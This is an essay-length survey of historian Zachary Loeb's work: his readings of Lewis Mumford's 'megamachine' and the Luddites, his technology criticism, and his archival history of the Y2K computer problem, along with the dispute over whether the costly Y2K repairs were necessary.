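# Zachary Loeb's historical critique of AI hype and apocalypse narratives

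## Zachary Loeb's career and the kinds of writing he does

Zachary Loeb is a historian of technology at Purdue University. He studies the risks of depending on computers, the critics who warned about those risks early, and the long history of predictions that machines will bring disaster. His main research subject is Y2K, the year 2000 computer problem. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, and nobody could be sure how every system would read "00". He also writes a blog, LibrarianShipwreck, and reviews books about technology. Companies that sell AI promise a transformed society, and some researchers and executives warn of human extinction. Loeb answers both with older cases in which people made similar promises and warnings about computers.

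### Training and present post

Loeb was a librarian before he was a historian. Yost, in *Zachary Loeb Named New Tomash Fellow*, lists a bachelor's degree from Ithaca College, a master's from the information school at the University of Texas at Austin and a second master's, in media, culture and communication, from New York University. In 2016 Loeb began a doctorate in the history and sociology of science at the University of Pennsylvania. The Charles Babbage Institute, an archive and research centre at the University of Minnesota, awarded him the 2021–22 Tomash Fellowship, which supports a doctoral student in the history of computing. He earned his doctorate with the dissertation *Approaching Midnight* (Loeb, 2023), which traced how the effort to fix Y2K made Americans face their dependence on computers.

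He is now an assistant professor of history at Purdue University and is still working on the Y2K book. Purdue gives the book's tentative title as *Almost Midnight*, with a subtitle that presents Y2K as a race to save the world. In March 2024 an episode of the podcast Peoples & Things, *Zachary Loeb on the History of the End of the World* (2024), called it forthcoming, and the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit that supports social research, describes him as completing it. He has already published part of the research as a chapter, *Waiting for Midnight* (Loeb, 2022), on how people perceived the risk.

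### What he studies

A historian of technology asks why a machine came into use when and where it did, and what changed as a result. Popular accounts usually go straight from the invention of a device to the change in society. In "Theses on Techno-Optimism", a blog essay that (Roughly) Daily's *If you fall in love with a machine there is something wrong* reprints at length, Loeb described scholars of technology as people who study everything that happens in between. This includes which conditions let people take up the new machine, who pushed for it because it would increase their power, who resisted it, what older systems it needed, where the money came from, and what other versions lost out before one design won. Historians call the belief that technology by itself drives history "technological determinism", and Loeb notes that in some academic circles the label is still an insult.

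He combines this with the history of disasters, which is why he likes to tell interviewers that he studies the end of the world, by which he means the history of an idea. As a doctoral student, he told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that he had always been interested in the notion that human beings would bring about the end through science and technology. He gave nearly the same answer in a December 2024 National Public Radio interview, transcribed in WEKU's *Y2K* (2024), where he described his subject as the idea that humanity's "romance with science and technology" leads inevitably to catastrophe. He does not treat catastrophe as inevitable himself. Asked whether society could cope with a threat like Y2K today, he borrowed a line from Lewis Mumford, the twentieth-century American critic of technology, who called himself a pessimist about probabilities and an optimist about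 possibilities.

Loeb also applies "the end of the world" to much more than extinction. Talking to Omnia about COVID-19, he said that crises have always meant people dealing with the end of the world as they know it, but that the pandemic would not be an extinction-level event. In that sense, a long failure of banks and telephones could count as the end of the world. People who work on existential risk use that term only for human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. When Loeb writes about AI, he and the people he criticises may therefore have disasters of very different sizes in mind.

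Much of Loeb's published work is technology criticism, which judges technologies by their effects on power, work and values as well as by how well they perform. While a product review tells you whether a phone's camera is good, a critic asks who assembled the phone, who collects the data, and what people can no longer do without one. The political theorist Langdon Winner compared the job to literary criticism, in a passage that Watson (2016) placed at the start of a report on the field. Winner observed that readers assume a literary critic means well by books, yet often accuse a critic of technology of being "antitechnology". In another chapter of that report, Tow Center's *Technology Criticism and Notions of Progress*, the philosopher Evan Selinger similarly complains that people use words like "paranoia" to deny such critics a fair hearing.

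### Where he publishes

Loeb tries out arguments on his blog, LibrarianShipwreck. It was running by June 2014, when another blogger's post, *luddites revisited*, quoted its essay on the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. In *What Technology Do We Really Need?*, a 2016 conference report, Loeb listed "terrible accordion player" among his occupations and gave his blogging name as "The Luddbrarian".

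That report began as a blog post, and a revised version then appeared in the online arm of boundary 2, a journal of literature and culture. The journal runs book reviews of several thousand words, and it ran his even longer 2018 essay on Mumford. In *Where We're Going, We'll Still Probably Need Roads*, Loeb praised the technology writer Paris Marx's book on Silicon Valley's transport schemes but regretted that a book about technology and cities had not engaged with Mumford. He joked that by saying so he risked becoming a caricature of himself as a reviewer.

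Loeb writes for general readers in Made by History, a series in which historians give the background to current news, first at The Washington Post and later at TIME. He wrote for the Post at the twentieth anniversary of Y2K. Bunk, a site that collects writing on American history, lists two more pieces from 2024. One was for people about to watch the new film *Y2K*. The other came out in July, days after a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Purdue University excerpts its opening lines, in which Loeb lists warnings of snarled air travel and unreachable bank accounts before explaining that experts had issued them about Y2K.

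His essays have also appeared in Real Life (an online magazine about living with technology), Just Tech (the Social Science Research Council's platform on technology and social justice), and Empty Set. He advised CNN on an eight-part series about Y2K and appeared in it as an expert.

### Two reviews

Loeb's *Does Facebook Have Politics?* (2020) reviews the second edition of Winner's *The Whale and the Reactor*, first published in 1986. Winner's best-known claim is that artifacts have politics, in either of two ways. Sometimes people choose a machine to settle a dispute, as when the owners of a nineteenth-century reaper factory mechanised it to break the union, not to make better or cheaper reapers. Other technologies can exist only with a certain kind of organisation, as nuclear weapons require secrecy and central control. Enthusiasts in 1986 expected computers to spread power, but Winner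 guessed that they would mostly give more of it to people who already had plenty.

Loeb compared this forecast with what happened in the Facebook years and concluded that Winner "was not wrong". But he considered the chapter on the 1970s movement for small-scale "appropriate technology" a historical curio and thought the discussion of nature barely touched on climate change. He also found Winner's fondness for New England town meetings somewhat romantic, since some people have always had more of a say in them than others. Still, he thought the book thoroughly deserved its new edition because it proved that people could have anticipated Facebook's troubles.

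It does prove that, since one person came close. It is harder to say what a reader in 1986 should have done with the warning. A reviewer in 2020 reads Winner's book knowing how things turned out, and publishers don't reissue the warnings that turned out to be wrong.

The 2016 conference report is about a four-word slogan, "The Tech We Need", which was that year's theme at the Personal Democracy Forum, a New York gathering on the internet and politics. Loeb attended and heard some of the three dozen or so speakers. "Tech" meant the internet and the devices that connect to it, so a conference in the United States in 2016 could discuss the technology people need without discussing water pipes that do not poison them. The word "we" was a bigger problem. Microsoft was the presenting sponsor, and its advertisement on the back of the booklet promised that "the future is what we make it". The speakers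 were mostly progressive, and several remarked that everyone has a smartphone, but miners, assembly workers and people who recycle electronic waste came up only in passing. On "need", Loeb replied that nobody in your city is going hungry for lack of the proper app.

He concluded that the forum spread an ideology of its own, whatever its organisers intended. He named it the New York Ideology, after the Californian Ideology, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1995 term for Silicon Valley's mixture of hippie style and free-market politics. Adherents of the New York version reject the libertarianism, talk sincerely about democracy and make room for critics, but they still believe the internet will improve society.

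Loeb argued that the critics at the forum worked as safety valves. One speaker disparaged Facebook and immediately added that he loved it, and another assured the audience that she was not against technology. The next speaker could then politely disagree and carry on. People at the forum also laughed off fears about AI as the paranoia of rich white men afraid of losing their place at the top of the food chain. An organiser could fairly object that this test is impossible to pass, since a conference that leaves critics out is propaganda and inviting them only makes the propaganda cleverer. Loeb's partial answer was to invite people who reject the forum's premise, along with some of Donald Trump's supporters, since the right had also used the internet very effectively.

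### Optimism, pessimism and the "techlash"

Loeb attacked a single event in the conference report, and in his two sets of "Theses" on LibrarianShipwreck he criticized the moods behind such events. Techno-optimism is the belief that more technology will, on the whole, solve social problems, and Loeb treats it as the ordinary outlook of a whole society. People can share it without paying close attention to what chief executives say, simply by being impressed by the latest phone or feeling resigned that there is no alternative.

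Loeb objects to technological optimism partly as a historian. Optimists assume that technology drives history in a good direction, a form of determinism that his colleagues work hard to refute. He grants that new machines have sometimes changed societies a great deal, though rarely at once and hardly ever alone. He also objects to what optimism does to people. Political progress is slow and often reverses, while the PlayStation really has improved over ten years, so people mistake the progress of their gadgets for their own and wait for an invention to fix what politics has not. This second objection is easier to dispute, because many optimists work hard for the future they hope for, and Loeb relies on examples such as phones and games consoles, which customers can do little to improve themselves.

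Loeb criticizes technological pessimism, the expectation that machines will mostly make things worse, more mildly than optimism. Patheos' *Technological Realism* quotes his central point, that both outlooks are "at base about stories" and that the real world of technology is too complex to force into two opposed stories. He sympathizes more with the pessimists, though, and closed the conference report with a line from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, whom he introduced as a "dead, but prescient, pessimist". Yet when he reviewed *Pressed for Time*, the sociologist Judy Wajcman's book on why people feel short of time, he praised her for balancing optimism and pessimism. He complained that most people who write such books want to sound critical while keeping an unshakable faith in technology.

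Loeb's distrust of half-hearted critics also shapes his view of the "techlash", journalists' name for the turn of press and public opinion against the big technology companies in the late 2010s. In a 2021 interview on Paris Marx's podcast, Tech Won't Save Us, he argued that the techlash is a narrative that suits Silicon Valley. His review of Winner the year before suggests why. He heard in the angry coverage of Facebook both a sense of betrayal and the excuse that nobody could have seen the trouble coming. That excuse spares people from answering for having ignored earlier critics, and it lets former enthusiasts present themselves as the first sceptics. Mumford and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Loeb discussed in the 2021 interview, had published their warnings by the 1970s. A Silicon Valley executive might reply that the techlash hurt the industry, since it ended with chief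 executives testifying before Congress.

### Three kinds of evidence

Loeb reads older critics and movements, chiefly Mumford and the Luddites, for arguments that still apply. He also works in archives, mainly in two collections on Y2K, to find out what people did about a disaster that others had predicted. He visited those collections twice, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's *Loeb Delivers 2022 Tomash Fellow Lecture on Y2K History*. He comments on AI as it develops, often drawing on Weizenbaum, as in the blog essay that (Roughly) Daily's *On the one hand the computer makes it possible in principle* (2023) recommended.

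## Readings of Lewis Mumford and the Luddites: who controls technology, and whether people can refuse it

Loeb takes most of his concepts from Lewis Mumford, who wrote about architecture, cities and literature before he wrote about machines. In his hopeful *Technics and Civilization* (1934), Mumford assumed that people who had lived through the First World War would put their machines to better use. Then his son died fighting in Italy in 1944, and a year later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 1959 Mumford was calling the book a museum piece. *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, Loeb's long 2018 essay, follows the gloomier, later Mumford, who wanted to know why people go along with technology that takes away their freedom.

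### The megamachine

In 1964 Mumford divided "technics", his word for tools and the skills and organisation around them, into democratic and authoritarian kinds. Democratic technics are small, need a person's active skill, leave that person in charge and do not ruin the environment. Authoritarian technics are large, are centrally controlled and reduce people to replaceable parts. He put nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers in the authoritarian group. He dated the first authoritarian technics to the fourth millennium BC, which he considered fairly recent.

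He chose that date because of the pyramids. The kings who built them could assemble more people than anyone had before, give each one a narrow task and direct them all to a single end. Mumford considered such a workforce literally a machine. His account of the *first megamachine* used a standard engineering definition of a machine as a combination of specialised parts that transmits motion and performs work under human control. The royal workforce fit that definition, with human bone, nerve and muscle as its parts.

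Mumford soon replaced the two kinds of technics with the "megamachine", the main idea of *The Myth of the Machine*, published in two volumes in 1967 and 1970. The word covers the whole arrangement of rulers, officials, soldiers, workers, money and equipment. Mumford believed it revived from the 1500s onwards and grew stronger when the French Revolution passed the king's power to the nation state, when governments enlisted scientists in the First World War, and when they acquired the atomic bomb.

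Mumford thought the computer completed the authoritarian system by giving rulers the full view of their subjects that they had always wanted. He predicted in 1970 that no action or conversation would escape the record. Loeb finds more insight into Google, Facebook and the US National Security Agency in that passage than in much of what people have written since. He thinks Mumford would have seen the personal computer, even though it put computing into private hands, as a democratic-looking gadget that draws its owner into an authoritarian system.

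Loeb calls Google, Facebook and Amazon examples of megatechnics, the large-scale technology that goes with a megamachine, and reserves "megamachine" for the wider system to which all three belong. Because Facebook is only one part of that system, a person can't escape the system by closing an account or moving to a better-behaved rival. For the same reason, Loeb has little faith in wikis, crowd-funding or digital currencies as cures for what the big companies have done to the internet.

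Mumford's 1970 passage is impressive, but it was one of many warnings at the time. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called his analysis "by now familiar" and remarked that readers in 1970 had a wide choice of books predicting disaster through overpopulation, pollution or nuclear war. With so many predictions in print, some were likely to come close. Mumford was also wrong at times, as when he doubted that computers could ever invent new programs, which AI systems now write routinely. His work gives Loeb a vocabulary for describing Google, but that is a poor reason to trust the next forecast from a critic of the same school.

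### The myth and the bribe

Mumford still had to explain why people obey. Nobody in postwar America had to force families to buy television sets.

Part of Mumford's explanation was the "myth of the machine", the belief that the megamachine is irresistible and will benefit everyone who does not oppose it. If the megamachine's power depends on belief, people can weaken it by ceasing to believe. Mumford therefore never became a fatalist, and he insisted that a society run by computers was possible but "not determined". Historians can help without predicting anything, because people find it harder to call a technology inevitable once they know who fought over it and what the alternatives were.

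The rest of Mumford's explanation was the bribe. The Frailest Thing's *The Magnificent Bribe* (2018) reprints a passage in which he granted that modern technics had kept one promise of democracy by giving everybody a share of the goods. He feared that people would give up the rest of democracy in return. Those who take the bribe may enjoy whatever the system provides, as long as they do not question it or ask for anything else. His 1970 list of bribes included things worth having, such as refrigerators, cars, telephones, washing machines and the computer. He told readers not to reject such things out of hand, and he rode in cars and talked to friends on the telephone himself.

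Loeb retold this argument for a wider audience in a later essay for Real Life, *The Magnificent Bribe*. He began by describing a familiar cycle in which a journalist exposes something a technology company has done, commentators join the criticism, everyone calls on the authorities to act, little changes, and a few weeks later it happens again. Meanwhile, the people who read these stories keep posting and replacing their phones. Loeb argues that they do so because the benefits are real and they don't want to give them up. Luxuries become necessities, as internet access has for many people, and companies then offer new products to solve the problems the last ones caused.

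AI appears in that essay once, in a list of new bribes that also includes virtual reality headsets, smart glasses, self-driving cars and NFTs (digital certificates of ownership, traded as art). Loeb did not say there what users of AI gain or what they give up for it. He returned to the idea in March 2025 with a blog post, LibrarianShipwreck's *The bargain we are being asked to ratify* (2025), and in its full title he calls AI "technological bribery". The bargain in the title comes from Mumford's 1964 sentence about the magnificent bribe.

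### Megatechnic blackmail

By 2018 hardly anyone needed persuading to use a computer, but many daily users had come to dislike what came with it. Mumford's idea of a bribe explains why people started using computers, and Loeb coined the term "megatechnic blackmail" to explain why they keep using them despite this dislike.

Loeb's main example is Facebook. A person joins early because the site promises something good, such as easy contact with friends, and the bribe is enough. Later she learns what the company does with her data and thinks about leaving. By then she no longer has much to gain from the site, but everybody she knows is on it, and if she quits she will not hear what is happening around her. Loeb supports this with the media scholar José van Dijck, who found that opting out of social media was hardly an option because "the norm is stronger than the law", and with Sherry Turkle's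 interviews with young people about their fear of missing out.

Economists call much of this a network effect. A service becomes more useful to each user as others join, so leaving it means giving up more. Blackmail normally involves someone making a threat, but this happens without anyone at Facebook threatening users. Loeb adds that there is also a social penalty. He argues that people who merely give up one site are tolerated, while those who say that others should refuse whole technologies are treated as cranks. He points to popular books on technology whose authors promise in the opening pages that they are not against it, because they know they would otherwise be treated the same way.

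Loeb holds that the megamachine tolerates minor criticism because its managers can use it for improvements, which also makes the theory hard to test. A company is being authoritarian if it ignores its critics and has absorbed them if it listens, so it is hard to think of anything it could do that would count against his view. The same difficulty came up with his "safety valves" at the Personal Democracy Forum, but here it extends to all of society.

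Smaller claims within the theory can fail, however. Loeb wrote that Facebook's hold over its users largely explained why no upstart network could challenge it. TikTok has since attracted more than a billion users, which is evidence against that claim, although people could join TikTok without leaving Facebook. TikTok's success isn't evidence against the megamachine, because TikTok is also megatechnics. Loeb partly concedes this problem at the end of the essay, where he says that a reader's verdict on Mumford's predictions probably depends as much on sharing Mumford's outlook as on anything Mumford wrote. That seems right, because the megamachine is a way of looking at a society, and Loeb has to use other people's research to measure anything.

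In *Hashtags Lean to the Right*, Loeb reviewed the sociologist Jen Schradie's study of political groups in North Carolina. Schradie found that conservative groups, whose members had more money and time, got more out of digital tools than working-class groups on the left. Loeb commented that Mumford and Weizenbaum, whom Mumford influenced, would not have been surprised. Schradie's study supports the view that computers give more power to those who already have it better than anything in Mumford's *The Myth of the Machine* does, because she could have found the opposite.

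### Whether only the well-off can refuse

Loeb raises this objection himself. He cites Laura Portwood-Stacer, who studied people who stay off Facebook and called their abstention a privilege not everyone has. In Real Life magazine, he similarly wrote that going without a phone may now be more a sign of privilege than having one. A courier who gets his jobs through an app can't give up his smartphone the way a novelist can.

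This supports Loeb's argument about blackmail, since people who cannot afford to leave have not freely agreed to stay. It weakens the case for refusal if refusing means private abstinence, but Loeb replies that it should not mean that. In *Specters of Ludd*, a review of Gavin Mueller's book *Breaking Things at Work*, he grants that switching off notifications or spending a day offline may help an individual, but he finds it hopelessly inadequate as a response to what social media has done to society. He wants people to treat machines as a political matter and act together. His model is the Luddites, a movement of workers who were certainly not rich.

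### The Luddites

In the 2018 essay Loeb remarked that anyone who urges others to refuse technology gets called a "Luddite". He had already written about the first "Luddite Awards", which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, announced in January 2015 for those it considered enemies of innovation. The winners included the Vermont legislature, for requiring labels on genetically modified food, the National Rifle Association, for opposing smart guns, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that defends civil liberties online. Loeb noticed that most of the winners supported some kind of regulation.

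The original Luddites were skilled craft workers whose employers brought in new machines and used them as an excuse to cut wages. They started breaking machines only after Parliament ignored their appeals to protect their trades, and they did so in the name of a mythical General Ludd, whom anyone could claim to be. They targeted workshops where the owner had used machinery to lower pay, and they had wide support in their communities. The movement ended because the government sent troops and the courts had many of the captured men hanged or transported overseas, not because its members came to see the benefits of progress.

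Loeb clearly sympathizes with the Luddites. In a 2014 post that *luddites revisited* quotes, he called today's technology firms the descendants, at least in spirit, of the machine owners. Even so, if the Luddites picked out particular machines and owners, then "Luddite" is a bad word for someone who hates technology in general. By 2019 Loeb thought the word might have become less of an insult as the public grew angrier with the big companies. That helps his cause, but it slightly weakens his 2018 claim that fear of such names keeps critics in line.

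### Luddism and the question of who decides

The Luddites left letters and scraps of song but no manifesto, so Luddism as an idea is largely the work of later writers, who disagree about it. Chellis Glendinning's neo-Luddite manifesto of 1990 called for dismantling computer technologies altogether. Mueller, a Marxist, counts many computer hackers as Luddites because they use their skill to frustrate companies that try to control users. Loeb expects this label to please neither the hackers nor the self-declared Luddites. Loeb also reviewed Matt Tierney's book on the critics of the 1960s and 1970s. Tierney describes Luddism as a way of taking apart machines that stunt human life or endanger the planet.

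The journalist Brian Merchant, author of *Blood in the Machine*, stays closer to the original workers. Working Library's *The real ones* quotes his definition of "true Luddism" as finding out where elites use technology to people's disadvantage and organising against it. Such a Luddite may love technology, as the weavers loved the handloom that sustained their way of life. Merchant proposes asking of any new system whether it sends profits upward while degrading a livelihood, and whether the people it affects have a democratic say.

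All of these writers need some way of telling bad machines from good ones. Loeb likes a phrase from one of the most famous Luddite letters, whose author promised to fight until the House of Commons put down "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality" (the common people) and repealed the law under which frame-breakers could hang. The phrase covers only harmful machines, but it leaves open who decides which ones are harmful. The letter-writer left that decision to Parliament, for which few working men could vote.

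Loeb would let the people affected by a technology decide about it. In *Why the Luddites Matter*, published on LibrarianShipwreck, he wrote that if the Luddites had won, we would still have technology, but we would live in a world where "communities have a say" in decisions about it. This is a guess, though the Luddites certainly wanted a say for themselves. But skilled knitters weren't the only people with an interest in the new machines. Families wanted cheaper stockings, and employers could hire less skilled workers to run the machines. Loeb saw this problem in Winner's town meetings, but he has not explained how a community of Luddites would avoid it.

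### Later gains

A history of the Luddites that ends with the hangings leaves out what later generations gained. People in Britain were on the whole much better off in 1900 than in 1812, and mechanised industry was a large part of the reason. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation made a general version of this argument in the first line of its awards announcement, crediting innovation with higher living standards, better health and a cleaner environment.

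Loeb answered that the foundation had assumed what it needed to prove, and that the benefits do not reach everybody. He gave the example of someone who lives beside a dump of discarded electronics and does not get the cleaner environment. He cited Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother*, a history of household technology, as evidence that inventions do not always do what their makers claim. He accepted that one could argue that innovation brings progress, and asked only that people weigh it against other values such as privacy and working conditions.

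This argument is a fair reply to a think tank that hands out joke prizes. It is weaker against a careful economic historian, who could accept that the gains were uneven and still conclude that they were enormous. The Luddites' case still holds, because a weaver who lost his living in 1812 gained nothing from the cheap shirts his grandson could buy, and he had no say in the trade-off. Mumford's answer was more demanding. Real Life quotes his advice that people should examine the social losses behind mechanical gains before accepting them, and decide whether the benefits justify the losses both immediately and in the long run. Neither Mumford nor Loeb has made that comparison for the textile industry, and letters from angry weavers could not supply the figures for it.

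### When refusal is possible

Loeb draws a lesson about timing from the Luddites, who attacked the new machines while workers still had the old skills and the public had not grown used to the goods. In Mumford's terms, they struck before most people had taken the bribe. Throughout Mueller's history of workplace resistance, Loeb likewise finds that resistance is usually strongest when a machine first arrives. Unfortunately, that is also when people know least about what the machine will do, although the Luddites had the advantage of seeing their wages fall.

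The neo-Luddites of 1990 were also early, writing before personal computers were everywhere and before anyone carried the internet in a pocket. Loeb says it is impossible to know whether heeding their manifesto would have prevented the present troubles. He was bolder in his review of Schradie, where he called the refusal to listen to such critics "arguably a fundamental cause" of the state of things. The cautious claim is better, because no one can test what would have happened if the public had listened.

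Loeb acknowledges that the early moment has passed for computers. He compares society to a train and leaves open whether the passengers should slow it down and switch tracks, or get off because the train itself is the problem. He writes that it is now easier to imagine the end of capitalism than the end of computers, and that many people who would welcome the first would be upset by the second. He says they would miss things like streaming music, video calls with distant relatives, and posting overly long book reviews online.

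## The archival history of Y2K: a predicted computer disaster and the work done to prevent it

Nobody can say what would have happened if the public had listened to the neo-Luddites of 1990, but people did listen to the warnings about Y2K. Experts said that computers would fail on a known date, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date came. Loeb thinks the repairs prevented a disaster, while his critics think most of the money did no good. The historical record does not fully settle the dispute.

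### Two missing digits

In *New Initials, Old Issues*, an essay on what Y2K can teach people about AI, Loeb (2026) explains the fault with the example of a computer calculating the age of someone born in 1950. In 1999, both 1999 minus 1950 and 99 minus 50 give 49, so leaving out the century does not change the answer. In 2000, the four-digit years give the correct age of 50, but the two-digit years give 00 minus 50, which is minus 50.

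A clerk would notice that an age of minus 50 must be an error. A computer might carry on as normal, because many programs do not use the date for anything important. It might also store the wrong number and corrupt a database, or stop working altogether. It was nearly impossible to predict which of these a particular system would do, so somebody had to check each one.

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s wrote years with two digits because memory was expensive, and they expected owners to replace the programs long before 2000. The habit lasted after memory became cheap, partly because it had become official. Organisations that exchange data have to agree on how to write a date, and Loeb found the two-digit year in two American standards, the federal standard FIPS PUB 4 of 1968 and the American National Standards Institute's ANSI X3.30-1971. Users of the federal standard could extend the year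 to four digits if their data covered more than one century, and the ANSI standard allowed the two-digit year only in certain circumstances. But the normal date still had six digits, two of them for the year.

### Early warnings and late hearings

The computer scientist Robert Bemer published the first known warning in 1971, when he advised "extreme caution" with two-digit years. In 1979 he wrote more plainly that programs might fail in 2000. Others found the fault by accident. A contributor to a Columbia Engineering oral history remembers a system that stored the year as a single digit and went wrong when 1989 became 1990. Out of curiosity, the same person set a home computer to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, switched it off, and came back ten minutes later to find that it gave the year as 1984.

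Most of the industry began to pay attention in 1993, when Peter de Jager wrote about the problem in the trade magazine Computerworld. He says the magazine chose the title, "Doomsday 2000".

Congress held its first hearing on Y2K in April 1996. Several witnesses told the House subcommittee that Y2K was an infrastructure issue that could affect water, gas, electricity, telephones and banks. In April 1998 the Senate set up its own special committee, which devoted its first hearing to the power grid, and Congress later also asked whether McDonald's was ready. In May 1998 President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting critical infrastructure, which acknowledged that automated and interlinked systems were creating "new vulnerabilities". A commission whose work led to the directive had used Y2K as an example.

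Loeb reads these documents as evidence that Americans were finding out what they depended on. Even people who had never touched a computer needed the ones at the power company. *Approaching Midnight* follows programmers, congressional committees, journalists and community groups as they tried to work out what the fault might do. Loeb argues that Y2K also revealed how fragile complex computer systems were. He objects to "the condescension of hindsight", which reduces the episode to a panic. He cites his 2022 Real Life essay, *Life's a Glitch*, which similarly argues that behind the hyperbolic headlines people were confronting the risks of a computerised world.

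This is the best-supported part of Loeb's history, because it would be true whatever had happened when 2000 began. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank backed to coordinate the work, reported that most organisations had no complete inventory of their computer systems before Y2K. They had to make one before they could repair anything.

### The repairs

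The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year. Where there was no room for that, programmers used a method called windowing, which the computer scientist Nir Oren described in The Conversation in 2019. A program might, for example, treat 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. This postponed the problem until 2051, when any such program still running will get the date wrong. If the fault was in a chip, somebody had to replace the hardware.

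The American government started late and then moved quickly. Congress's auditors, the GAO, reported in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) that major federal agencies had 21 percent of their most important systems ready in May 1997 and 99.9 percent by December 1999. The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business together spent about $100 billion. Nobody agreed on how to count the worldwide cost. Estimates included $320 billion from the research firm International Data Corporation and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist.

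### Sober experts and the end of the world

In his NPR interview, which WEKU published, Loeb distinguished between what the experts said and what the public remembers. By the start of 1999, he said, the people working on the repairs expected nothing worse than a "bump in the road". But people working hard at computers made dull television. Reporters speculated about nuclear bombs going off on their own, and advertisers sold survival kits. Princeton Public Library's *Happy birthday, Y2K!* describes a cover on which Time magazine asked whether this was the end of the world and promised "a guide to millennium madness". Loeb is fonder of the groups who prepared by planning food banks and getting to know their neighbours, though they got less attention than people buying shotguns.

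The Cooperation Center fits Loeb's picture of the sober expert because from September 1999 it predicted few or no serious disruptions, but other experts fit it less well. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, surveyed ten of the largest utility firms and said he was concerned about power shortages. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, to fail. Tests near the end of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a semi-official British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year.

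In his twentieth-anniversary essay for The Washington Post, which also ran in the Minnesota Star Tribune as *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly* (2019), Loeb acknowledged that not everyone who predicted doom was on the fringe. Many serious people overestimated the danger, although those who kept testing lowered their estimates before January 1, 2000.

### What went wrong in January 2000

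There were many small failures. The Pentagon could not process data from one of its satellite-based intelligence systems and did not fully restore it until 3 January. An American system that warns pilots of dangerous low-level winds failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* lists failures abroad from the Senate committee's final report. Prison doors malfunctioned in British Columbia, an Italian court system erased all its data for 1999, and Korea University gave its graduates certificates dated 1900. Fifteen percent of small businesses in France reported malfunctions.

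The true number was probably higher, because nobody benefits from announcing computer failures. The Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international website, even though reliable news services had found some in those countries. Still, the committee knew of no serious disruption anywhere, and it judged that the spending had been necessary.

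### The countries that did little

The Australian economist John Quiggin disagrees. He argued in newspaper columns in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated, and in *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) examined what happened to the people who ignored it. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country confined its repairs to critical systems. Much of eastern Europe did almost nothing. Many schools and small firms in English-speaking countries had not prepared either. Few of them had any trouble. If computers mostly kept working without repairs, then repairs cannot be the main reason the others kept working.

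Quiggin also thought people could have known this beforehand. Many organisations started their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their computers were already handling the new dates. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999. Because no critical failures were reported that year, he argued, the best forecast was that 2000 would have none either. He would have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and followed a policy of "fix on failure" for the rest, repairing them only if they broke.

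Quiggin attributed the overspending to the risks managers faced. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for being right and might be sued for being wrong. One who repaired everything was safe, because if nothing happened, the repairs would seem to have worked. Such lawsuits are more common in English-speaking countries, where the big Y2K programmes were. The columnist Larry Seltzer, in eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K*, suspected a good deal of lying to earn consulting fees. Quiggin's explanation is better because it also accounts for the people who had nothing to sell.

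Writing that January, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (2000) argued that the self-congratulatory account lost all credibility when midnight passed without harm in Asia and Russia. But like Loeb later, she held that the people who ran the machines had taken the scare seriously. She thought this revealed a widespread distrust of the systems everyone depended on.

### Replies to Quiggin

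Loeb answered in The Washington Post that many other countries relied less on computers and could borrow solutions that Americans had already paid for. Quiggin had rejected both points earlier. He wrote that Italy was full of computers, and that a country with older machines should have suffered more because the fault was worst in old code. He also asked why Australia had not waited and borrowed solutions too.

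According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, countries that started late benefited from the work of those that started early. In 1996, repairing a line of business code cost one or two dollars, and forecasters expected the price to pass four dollars by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few pennies. The early starters also learned that dangerous chips were found in only a few situations, so latecomers did not have to repeat the search. This explains how Italy could do less and still be safe, but other countries had to do the work first. The center argued that the countries most dependent on computers could not risk waiting, though it is debatable whether Australia was one of them.

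The center was less convincing about money. It calculated how much each of 50 countries had spent, adjusted for the number of automated systems there, and concluded that the real differences were much smaller than they appeared. But the adjusted figures ran from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, which is 159 times as much. Bulgaria may have had fewer computers, but that cannot explain the gap because the figures already account for it. Cheaper late repairs would explain some of the gap.

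According to the Senate committee, outsiders also underestimated how much work the slower countries did in the last two months of 1999. Some of it was crude. Many organisations set their computers' clocks back, and others switched to manual operation for the night or kept extra staff on hand.

None of this explains much about small businesses. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which ran the American effort, suggested that small firms had fixed their problems quickly without telling anyone. It cited surveys in which more than 70 percent of companies had Y2K glitches before the new year. The public noticed almost none of these glitches. Quiggin replied that this was what he meant by "fix on failure."

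The official reviews of 2000 could have settled some of this, but most came from the bodies that had run or promoted the repairs. The GAO was more independent, though it had issued more than 160 reports and statements on Y2K, and it looked for management lessons rather than comparing costs with benefits. Quiggin also had a reputation to protect, but he made his prediction before 2000 and it came true.

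### One case and no control

Measuring what the repairs achieved would have required leaving the computers in some randomly chosen offices unrepaired and comparing those offices with the rest. Nobody did this, and the test can't be run now. Comparing countries is a poor substitute, because Italy differed from the United States in much more than its attitude to Y2K, and it benefited from American work. The Cooperation Center conceded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

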